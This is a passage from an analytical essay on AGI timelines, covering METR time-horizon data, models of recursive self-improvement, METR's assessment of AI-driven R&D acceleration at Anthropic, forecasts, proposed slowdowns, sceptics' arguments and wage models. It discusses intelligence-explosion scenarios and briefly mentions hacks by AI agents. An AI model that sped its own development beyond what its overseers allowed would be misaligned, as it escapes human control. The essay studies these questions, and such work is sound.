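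OpenAI's numbers support him in part. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these rates, and treating each range as its midpoint, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of a year and a half.

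A fit to two success rates a month is crude, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. But the results suggest how Naam and the believers in the trend can both be partly right. Agents at OpenAI have become much better at long tasks but still fail a fair share of short ones. Someone who needs reliability sees almost no progress, while someone who accepts an even chance of success sees progress with a doubling time between METR's old figure and its new one.

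Part of the gap also comes from how the two sides count hours. METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelancer would be, and an insider who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. The mix of work matters too, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

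Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real work, and METR warns on its page that agents do worse on messy tasks. His evidence that the growth in these horizons is an illusion is much weaker. If OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon kept doubling every five months from October 2026, it would reach a working month in spring 2029, about two years later than the benchmark trend implies.

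### How long a horizon would amount to AGI?

A working month is a convenient target, but nothing about AGI requires that length. A different length would change the forecast less than one might expect. A working year of 2,000 hours is only 3.6 doublings further on, which would take about 13 more months at the faster rate. It is harder to say whether a long horizon of any length would amount to AGI.

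Reliability is one reason for doubt. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50 per cent success rate a low bar. If an AI had an 80 per cent chance of completing each of the eighteen audit tasks it takes over, failures were independent and nobody checked the results, it would get all eighteen right in about 2 per cent of audits. If someone caught every failure and each retry was as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the AI would need only 1.25 attempts per task on average. But GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and retrying would not help with those. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but says that measuring one at 99 per cent would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

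The other reason is that length isn't the only thing that makes work hard. Already in 2025, when people were reading METR's chart as proof that AGI was less than five years away, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected to that inference. METR gives its human testers and its AI agents the same instructions and very little background. An AI with a one-month horizon would therefore resemble a good contractor who can finish a month-long project for a new client. An auditor in her fifth year with a client also remembers which explanations turned out to be false last time. Hendrycks and colleagues would count that ability to learn from experience as part of AGI, but METR's tasks barely test it.

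## The assumption that AI will speed up its own development

The cautious form of the argument from exponential progress assumes a constant doubling time. Many people who expect AGI within a few years assume that the doubling time will shrink, because AI will do the research that improves AI. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

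The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

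AI that can design better AI won't necessarily speed up its own development. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines could keep designing better machines forever while taking longer over each one.

### A simple model

Economists who study growth have a formula that captures this. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let S be the effort that goes into research. Then:

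growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time A doubles.

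While people do the research, S doesn't depend on A, and companies have to keep adding staff and compute to offset the rising difficulty. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that S rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

The growth of A speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, A grows at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In both columns of the table, the first doubling takes a year.

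| Doubling of A | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 48 |

When λ is 1 and β is 0.5, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, which would double the growth rate. Further improvements are also harder to find, which reduces the doubled rate by 29 per cent, so the growth rate is 1.41 times as high as before. Five doublings take less than three years. The formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so it must stop applying before then.

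When the values are swapped, the fifth doubling alone takes four years. AI still does all the research and the software never stops improving, so this is recursive self-improvement without an explosion.

### Scarce compute for experiments

The model so far covers only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas, usually by training an AI system with some change and seeing whether it does better, which takes a lot of compute. Copying an AI researcher thousands of times doesn't give a company any more chips to run these tests on.

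Suppose that research effort is a mixture of thinking and compute, with thinking given a weight of α (alpha) between 0 and 1. If the supply of chips stays fixed, S rises only as fast as A^α, and growth accelerates only if α × λ is larger than β. In the explosive case, where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, a weight of 0.7 for thinking means that each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, a much gentler acceleration than before. With a weight of 0.4, each doubling takes 7 per cent more time than the last, so growth gradually slows.

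Even this version may be generous, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. If a project takes three months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, an AI that thought instantly would still need three months, and a cleverer AI would finish no sooner unless it could shorten the wait. It might well do so, since a better researcher can choose more informative experiments or run them at a smaller scale, and companies keep buying more chips. Scarce compute is a good reason to expect a smaller acceleration than Good did, but it doesn't show that there will be none.

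### METR's study inside Anthropic

Nobody has reliable values for λ and β in AI research, so for years people argued mostly from guesses. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the assessment at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

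METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. On Epoch's own index, a gain of about five points has gone with a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. If the same holds for Anthropic's version, doubling the pace of improvement would halve the time the horizon takes to double.

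AI development can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI attributed the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, which people invented. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the more recent speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

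Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index on which Anthropic grades its own research by AI involvement, from none to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude could complete most of the task from a general instruction, under human oversight, in 26 per cent of the measured work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude had full autonomy in none of the measured work, and Anthropic's staff still did the research, mostly with AI as an assistant.

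Other measures gave much larger numbers than METR's. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that under standard economic assumptions the figure would imply coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. His result holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic's caveat makes doubtful, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the newest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put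 little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company.

These numbers imply very different values of λ. If research effort doubled when the pace of progress doubled, λ would be about 1. If effort rose 12-fold for the same doubling in pace, λ would be about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is 2. Both calculations ignore β, so the true values would be somewhat higher. An explosion is quite likely if λ is 1 but hard to get if it is 0.28.

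A doubled pace also does not by itself show which kind of growth is under way. While AI is taking over research from people, effort rises quickly because AI does a larger share of the work every month, so progress would speed up for a while even if λ were smaller than β. The difference would show only once AI did nearly all the research and further increases in effort had to come from better software or more chips. Anthropic was far from that point in October.

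METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This finding weighs against the argument that scarce compute will limit AI's ability to speed up its own development, and it is the one that most worries people who fear an intelligence explosion. It is also one of the least secure, because METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in, and METR said it wasn't confident in its assessment.

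Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could say which of its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers have to take the 80 per cent figure and the absence of bottlenecks largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a road map for going faster.

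There are still reasons to trust METR. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, and thezvi notes that its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. It was also willing to criticize its host, Anthropic, judging that the company's August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

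The harder problem is that the index consists of tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and AI improves fastest on those. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Much of AI research is messy, since somebody has to decide which question is worth an expensive experiment. METR listed two more ways in which its figure could be too high. It might have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the figure could also be too low, because the index has sometimes understated the growth in what models achieve in practice, and some growth rates had risen again recently.

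Data on how reliably Anthropic's agents finish real assignments could settle this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam mostly leaves Anthropic out of his comparison of benchmarks with real work because the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He found that agents' 80 per cent horizon on such work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, AI may be doubling the pace at which models improve on tests while speeding up their improvement much less on the kind of work an audit firm would delegate.

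### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved earlier and later several times in 2025 and 2026, and people often compare dates that refer to different events. The forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, are the easiest to follow because the group defines its milestones and publishes its revisions.

| Forecast made | By | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
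| April 2025 | AI 2027 | AI does the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Spring 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (median) |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI can take over AI research | 2027 |

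The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December revision as a delay to a "doom timeline". Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's study followed, and the group called it the biggest single influence on its November forecast. thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

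The forecast dates for different milestones fall close together because AI is assumed to speed up its own development. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumed that people working without AI would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and that the coder would make progress in AI software five times as fast. At that speed, the four years of work would take about ten months. If the true multiplier were 2, it would take two years, so a modest error in the multiplier can shift the end of the forecast considerably.

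Others have converged on similar dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that AI with all the cognitive abilities people have was five to ten years away, and has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning is March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But that share has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent and can't keep rising at that pace for long, and the last tasks to be automated are probably the hardest.

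thezvi, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below one half and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks that some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that what they learned from it had been visible for months in the companies' own statements.

That criticism is fair. The AI Futures Project's expected date for automated coding went from 2027 to about 2030 and back to 2028 within a year, so its forecasts partly track the latest data. The agreement among forecasters in November is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them were reacting to the same study and couldn't see most of its key evidence. It is reasonable to take the possibility of AGI in 2027 seriously while planning for it to take until the 2030s.

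### The premise that nobody stops it

The AI Futures Project's recent forecast dates all assume that AI development is not deliberately slowed. In April 2025, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumed "no government or self-imposed slowdown", and the November 2026 forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. These are estimates of how soon AI could automate AI research if people let it. The condition affects the odds, but news reports tend to omit it. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman researcher by a given date without a slowdown, and a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out by then, the overall chance is 35 per cent.

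Slowing AI development became a serious proposal on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. The essay followed several high-profile hacks by AI agents. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, but Trump's opposition matters more, since a binding American limit would be hard to impose without his support.

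METR was working inside Anthropic when Amodei made his call, and its estimate that the pace had doubled applies to the following month. This doesn't prove bad faith, because models that finished training in October had been in preparation for months, but it shows how hard it is for a company to slow down when its rivals may not. Each company gains from a general slowdown but gains more if only its rivals slow down. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish pointed to outside evaluators working inside the company as part of its commitment to pacing, although evaluators can only report a breach.

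Companies would also have to agree on what to slow. *AI #196*, by thezvi, mentions that OpenAI proposed in November to pace development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on it would have allowed models that had learned to reason through problems and work as agents.

The AI Futures Project has called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Both therefore want to prevent the uninterrupted development that their forecasts assume. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal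 reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The case was about three weeks old in early December. Using a consumer-protection law to stop a whole field of research would be a large step for any court, and even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the suit.

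A deliberate slowdown could delay the transition, but it is a weaker reason to think the transition might never come. Halving Anthropic's pace in October would have returned it to the pace of 2024 and 2025, when progress was already fast enough to surprise most forecasters. Preventing AGI altogether would require every capable developer to stop indefinitely. Even then, people could keep handing over more of their thinking to existing AI.

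## The argument that present methods will fall short

AI progress could also stall without anybody deciding to stop it. Companies make today's models by training a large neural network to predict text, then improving it with reinforcement learning. Scaling up this recipe with more data and compute has worked well so far, but sceptics think it will never produce some of the abilities that AGI requires.

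Many optimists agree with the sceptics about what present methods lack. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April 2026 that researchers still had to solve continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Yet he expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, so he must think they will solve these problems soon. Besides listing the gaps, sceptics therefore need to give a reason to expect them to persist while companies keep improving their methods.

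### What today's models lack

A person can learn from a mistake by the next day, but a language model normally can't, because its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed once it is in use. Software can partly make up for this by saving notes and showing them to the model later. Help of this kind raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

An audit firm could keep similar notes on each client. But notes store facts, like the address in Otto's notebook, better than they store skills. An auditor who has questioned a hundred finance directors may notice when one is being evasive without being able to explain how. Short puzzle games can't show whether notes would be enough for this kind of skill.

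Models may also learn inefficiently during training. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in October 2025 that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw", as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning and then be graded only on its final answer. If the answer is right, training strengthens every step, including mistaken ones. People can find the step where they went wrong and learn from a few attempts. Karpathy expected a major new algorithm to deal with this and thought the field would then need "three or four or five more", but he considered the problems solvable.

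Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that scaling language models won't be enough and that AI needs world models, according to OraCore's *Why Jensen Huang Is Wrong About AGI Being Achieved*. A world model is a system's internal picture of how an environment works, which it can use to predict the effects of its actions. Gary Marcus has campaigned for a version made of explicit symbols, like the pieces and rules of a board game.

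Astra built something of this kind. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, it recorded the position of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts, and worked out what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". The result supports his view that AI needs such models, but it also suggests that a company can get them without giving up language models. It is hard to judge how far OpenAI departed from earlier methods because, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how Astra works.

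Marcus regards the robustness of this ability as the key question, and the evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics most on reliability. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he said he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". A researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model. The page worked, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher gave AI a 10 per cent chance of getting it right first time by the end of 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by late 2027.

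Those are anecdotes, and neither involved Astra, but Astra's scores are also uneven. The AGI Society lists 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents, compared with nearly full marks on the hardest mathematics.

There is little evidence about Astra's physical skill, because the published tests took place on computers. Other systems drive cars, and Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, but Waymo's software can't cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. This gap is decisive under Restrepo's definition of AGI, which includes bricklaying, but it matters much less for a post-automation world, which involves only cognitive work.

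Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on a fixed set of tasks don't establish AGI, because researchers originally used the term for systems with robust, flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason not to infer AGI from a benchmark, but a weaker reason to think that present methods can't produce robust competence, which might improve along with the scores.

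### The Marcus and Brundage test

One way to make the dispute more precise is to choose the tasks in advance. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), Marcus did this with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They agreed on ten tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and summarise it accurately |
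| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
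| The very best | Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help |
| | Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. Those odds are fair only if the chance of success is about 91 per cent, so Brundage was very confident. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, roughly a million dollars of compute and ten weeks of one person's work. The AI systems can be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten separate systems wouldn't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend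 on advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. An automated news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he credited Astra with one or two after Huang's announcement. By either count, AI is well short of eight, with about a year left.

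The bet may be closer than that count suggests. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced within days of Marcus's post, is relevant to the last two tasks in the table, which Marcus and Brundage put among the hardest, but it doesn't settle either one. The judges would have to decide whether the proof is a paradigm-shifting discovery, and a footnote to the bet requires 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Some tasks may also be feasible before anyone demonstrates them, because nobody has an obvious commercial reason to test, for example, whether a model laughs at the right moments in a film.

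Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is fair, because an AI that managed all six of the easier tasks would still need two of the four hardest, and hardly any well-educated adult could write both a Pulitzer-calibre book and an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage say, but seven wouldn't be strong evidence against it.

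### A proof that AGI is out of reach?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious argument. It uses theoretical computer science to try to prove that no method of learning from data, present or future, can produce human-like AI in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer with perfect data. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the engineer can draw as many pairs as she likes. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that meets this standard:

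chance of a human-like response ≥ (human-like responses ÷ possible responses) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin. If 5 of 100 possible responses are ones a person might give, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer may also fail to find such a program on some attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that if it was still infeasible, the real one would be too.

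The proof uses a reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It involves an endless supply of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

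Now suppose that somebody had a fast learning machine for human behaviour:

1. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and let it produce a program.
2. Test the program on new strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats a coin toss, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If no fast method for that problem exists, the learning machine can't exist either.

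Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof's first step. The machine was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is highly structured, as when chess players' moves follow the rules of the game. A machine could learn such patterns well and still be useless on arbitrary strings.

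Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if sound, would also rule out things neural networks can already do. Its mathematics stays the same when "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs more than a decade ago. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Hirahara's paper gives another reason for doubt. He notes that in his hard cases it is easy to find a rule that fits the data, and the hard part is deciding whether such a rule can fit into a short program. The difficulty therefore depends largely on K, the limit on program length. An engineer who could use a longer program could handle those particular cases, and AI companies have been paying for longer programs for years.

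Defenders of the theorem could reply that people with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, so some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as arbitrary strings. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the written working. Leaving it out may create an artificial problem, like predicting a message encrypted with a secret key. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues on the narrower point that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and they are right about that.

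The theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast method, even one that makes random choices. This is close to the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which is still open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026, is a stronger assumption. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n true or false values satisfies a list of conditions, grows exponentially with n.

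According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n ÷ √log n) steps. When n is 10,000, that number has more than a thousand digits, ignoring constant factors, whereas 10,000 cubed is only a trillion. The algorithm is far from running in polynomial time, so the refutation doesn't affect the theorem, though it slightly weakens the practical conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that learning human behaviour would take "astronomical" resources, but NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time methods, and nobody can now cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that slower methods must take exponential time.

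Even if the proof were repaired, a lot of automation would still be possible, because the proof concerns AI that behaves like people. An AI can match invoices without making the same choices or mistakes as a human auditor.

### The sceptics' record

Van Rooij and colleagues also predicted that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". Sceptics have made many such predictions, and some now look wrong. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus argued that the scaling trend was already fading. He had some evidence, since OpenAI's models had barely improved at predicting text since GPT-4, but that stall soon ended and METR's time horizon kept growing.

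Models also overcame tests that had looked like barriers. Their scores on FrontierMath rose much faster than even the optimistic Todd had forecast. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports François Chollet saying, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, that the best models scored below 1 per cent. Astra far surpassed that within months. Chollet had said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, so he can't easily dismiss this result.

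Other sceptical predictions have held. Elon Musk forecast in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus correctly disagreed in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. His Fortune article of February 2025 argued that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, which is still true. But companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on software that gives models tools and memory, so an argument against pure scaling now has little bearing on their methods.

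Marcus's guess about Astra has been fairly accurate so far. On 3 September he expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. METR's November results showed much the same split.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a forum post from 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 people would broadly agree that language models were plateauing. That now looks unlikely. It also predicted that AI would beat many kinds of unfamiliar video games by then, which Astra has already partly achieved. Its prediction that AI still wouldn't write clever prose or come up with great business ideas remains open.

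Sceptics have generally done badly when they predicted that AI would fail a specific test with right answers, and much better when they doubted its competence at open-ended tasks. This may be partly because open-ended competence is harder to measure, so wrong predictions about it take longer to disprove.

### Why both sides have good examples

Jagged capability explains much of this mixed record. Karpathy observed that the best models can solve complex mathematical problems and still struggle with "some very dumb problems". In 2025 researchers at Apple tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models solved it with a few disks but failed with more. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. Marcus called his essay on the result "A knockout blow for LLMs" (large language models),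 and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he still thinks the Apple researchers were right. They may have been, but the result wasn't a knockout, since later language models proved new theorems.

Optimists and sceptics both reason about AI as they would about a person. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so anyone who can solve research-level mathematics can almost certainly follow a routine office procedure. Optimists therefore infer that a model that can do such mathematics can do other mental work too, while sceptics who see a model fail at a child's puzzle infer that its mathematics must be imitation. Neither inference is safe, because an AI's strengths depend heavily on what its makers could train it to do.

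Most definitions of AGI require competence at nearly all cognitive tasks, so a serious weakness matters more than a spectacular strength. OpenAI's Greg Brockman seemed to accept this earlier in 2026, when he put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80 per cent. He expected AGI to be better at some tasks than others, but good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. A firm deciding what to automate can apply a lower standard, because it can give AI the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people.

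### Handing over work without AGI

An unreliable AI can still take over work if checking it is cheap. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person redoes every failure, using the AI takes c + (1 − p) × h hours on average. That is less than h whenever:

c < p × h

For a ten-hour task with a 60 per cent success rate, AI saves time as long as checking takes less than six hours. At a 90 per cent success rate, checking can take nearly nine. The formula assumes that the person spots every failure, which would have been hard with the Epoch researcher's web page because it worked but was wrong. AI can also save time without taking over the thinking. Halperin's three hours with GPT-5.6 may have been quicker than moving the playlists by hand, but he was paying attention throughout.

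Many cognitive tasks have answers that are much quicker to check than to produce, and few of those tasks require long-term memory. A system without it could not count as AGI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, but could still do most of the tasks in an audit for every firm in the country. AI could therefore take over most cognitive work without meeting a strict definition of AGI. If progress had stalled for good, the world would then meet only half of the definition of a post-automation world, though the effect on auditors might be the same. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, similarly argues that AI could make schools' assumptions obsolete before it met every philosopher's definition of AGI.

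The missing abilities would matter more when new kinds of work appeared. An AI that can't learn on the job would have to wait for its makers to train it, and people would do the new tasks until then.

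## Whether AGI would end the need for human work

Human work might continue even if developers filled all of these gaps and built machines that could do every task people can do, bricklaying included. In the main economic models of such a world, people who can do something useful can still earn something by doing it. Economists disagree about how much they would earn and whether they could live on it.

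### Why wages might rise and then fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide human work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine would need. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people but takes far more compute than adding up numbers in a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises exponentially over time.

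In the long run, the answer depends on whether there is a limit to how complex the tasks people can do are. There may be one, because the human brain has finite computing power. In that case, machines eventually pass the limit and can do every task from then on. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people. In Korinek and Suh's example of this case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by the same percentage every year and never reaches zero.

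It is hard to see how a finite brain could perform tasks of unlimited complexity. The idea that task complexity has no upper limit makes more sense if it describes what a society allows machines to do. Korinek and Suh also suggest this reading, since people may decide never to automate some of the work of judges, priests or lawmakers.

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs usually recombine existing small tasks rather than add new ones. Writing prompts for AI, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading the result and judging it.

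Wages can fall long before machines can do everything. Tasks in the model are complements, which means that doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. An audit with flawless arithmetic is still a poor audit if nobody questions the finance director. Suppose that an economy has ten units of machinery for every unit of labour, and let s be the share of tasks that machines do. With productivity at 1 and a moderate degree of complementarity (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), Korinek and Suh's formulas become:

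output = 1 ÷ (s² ÷ 10 + (1 − s)²)

wage = ((1 − s) × output)²

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 99% |
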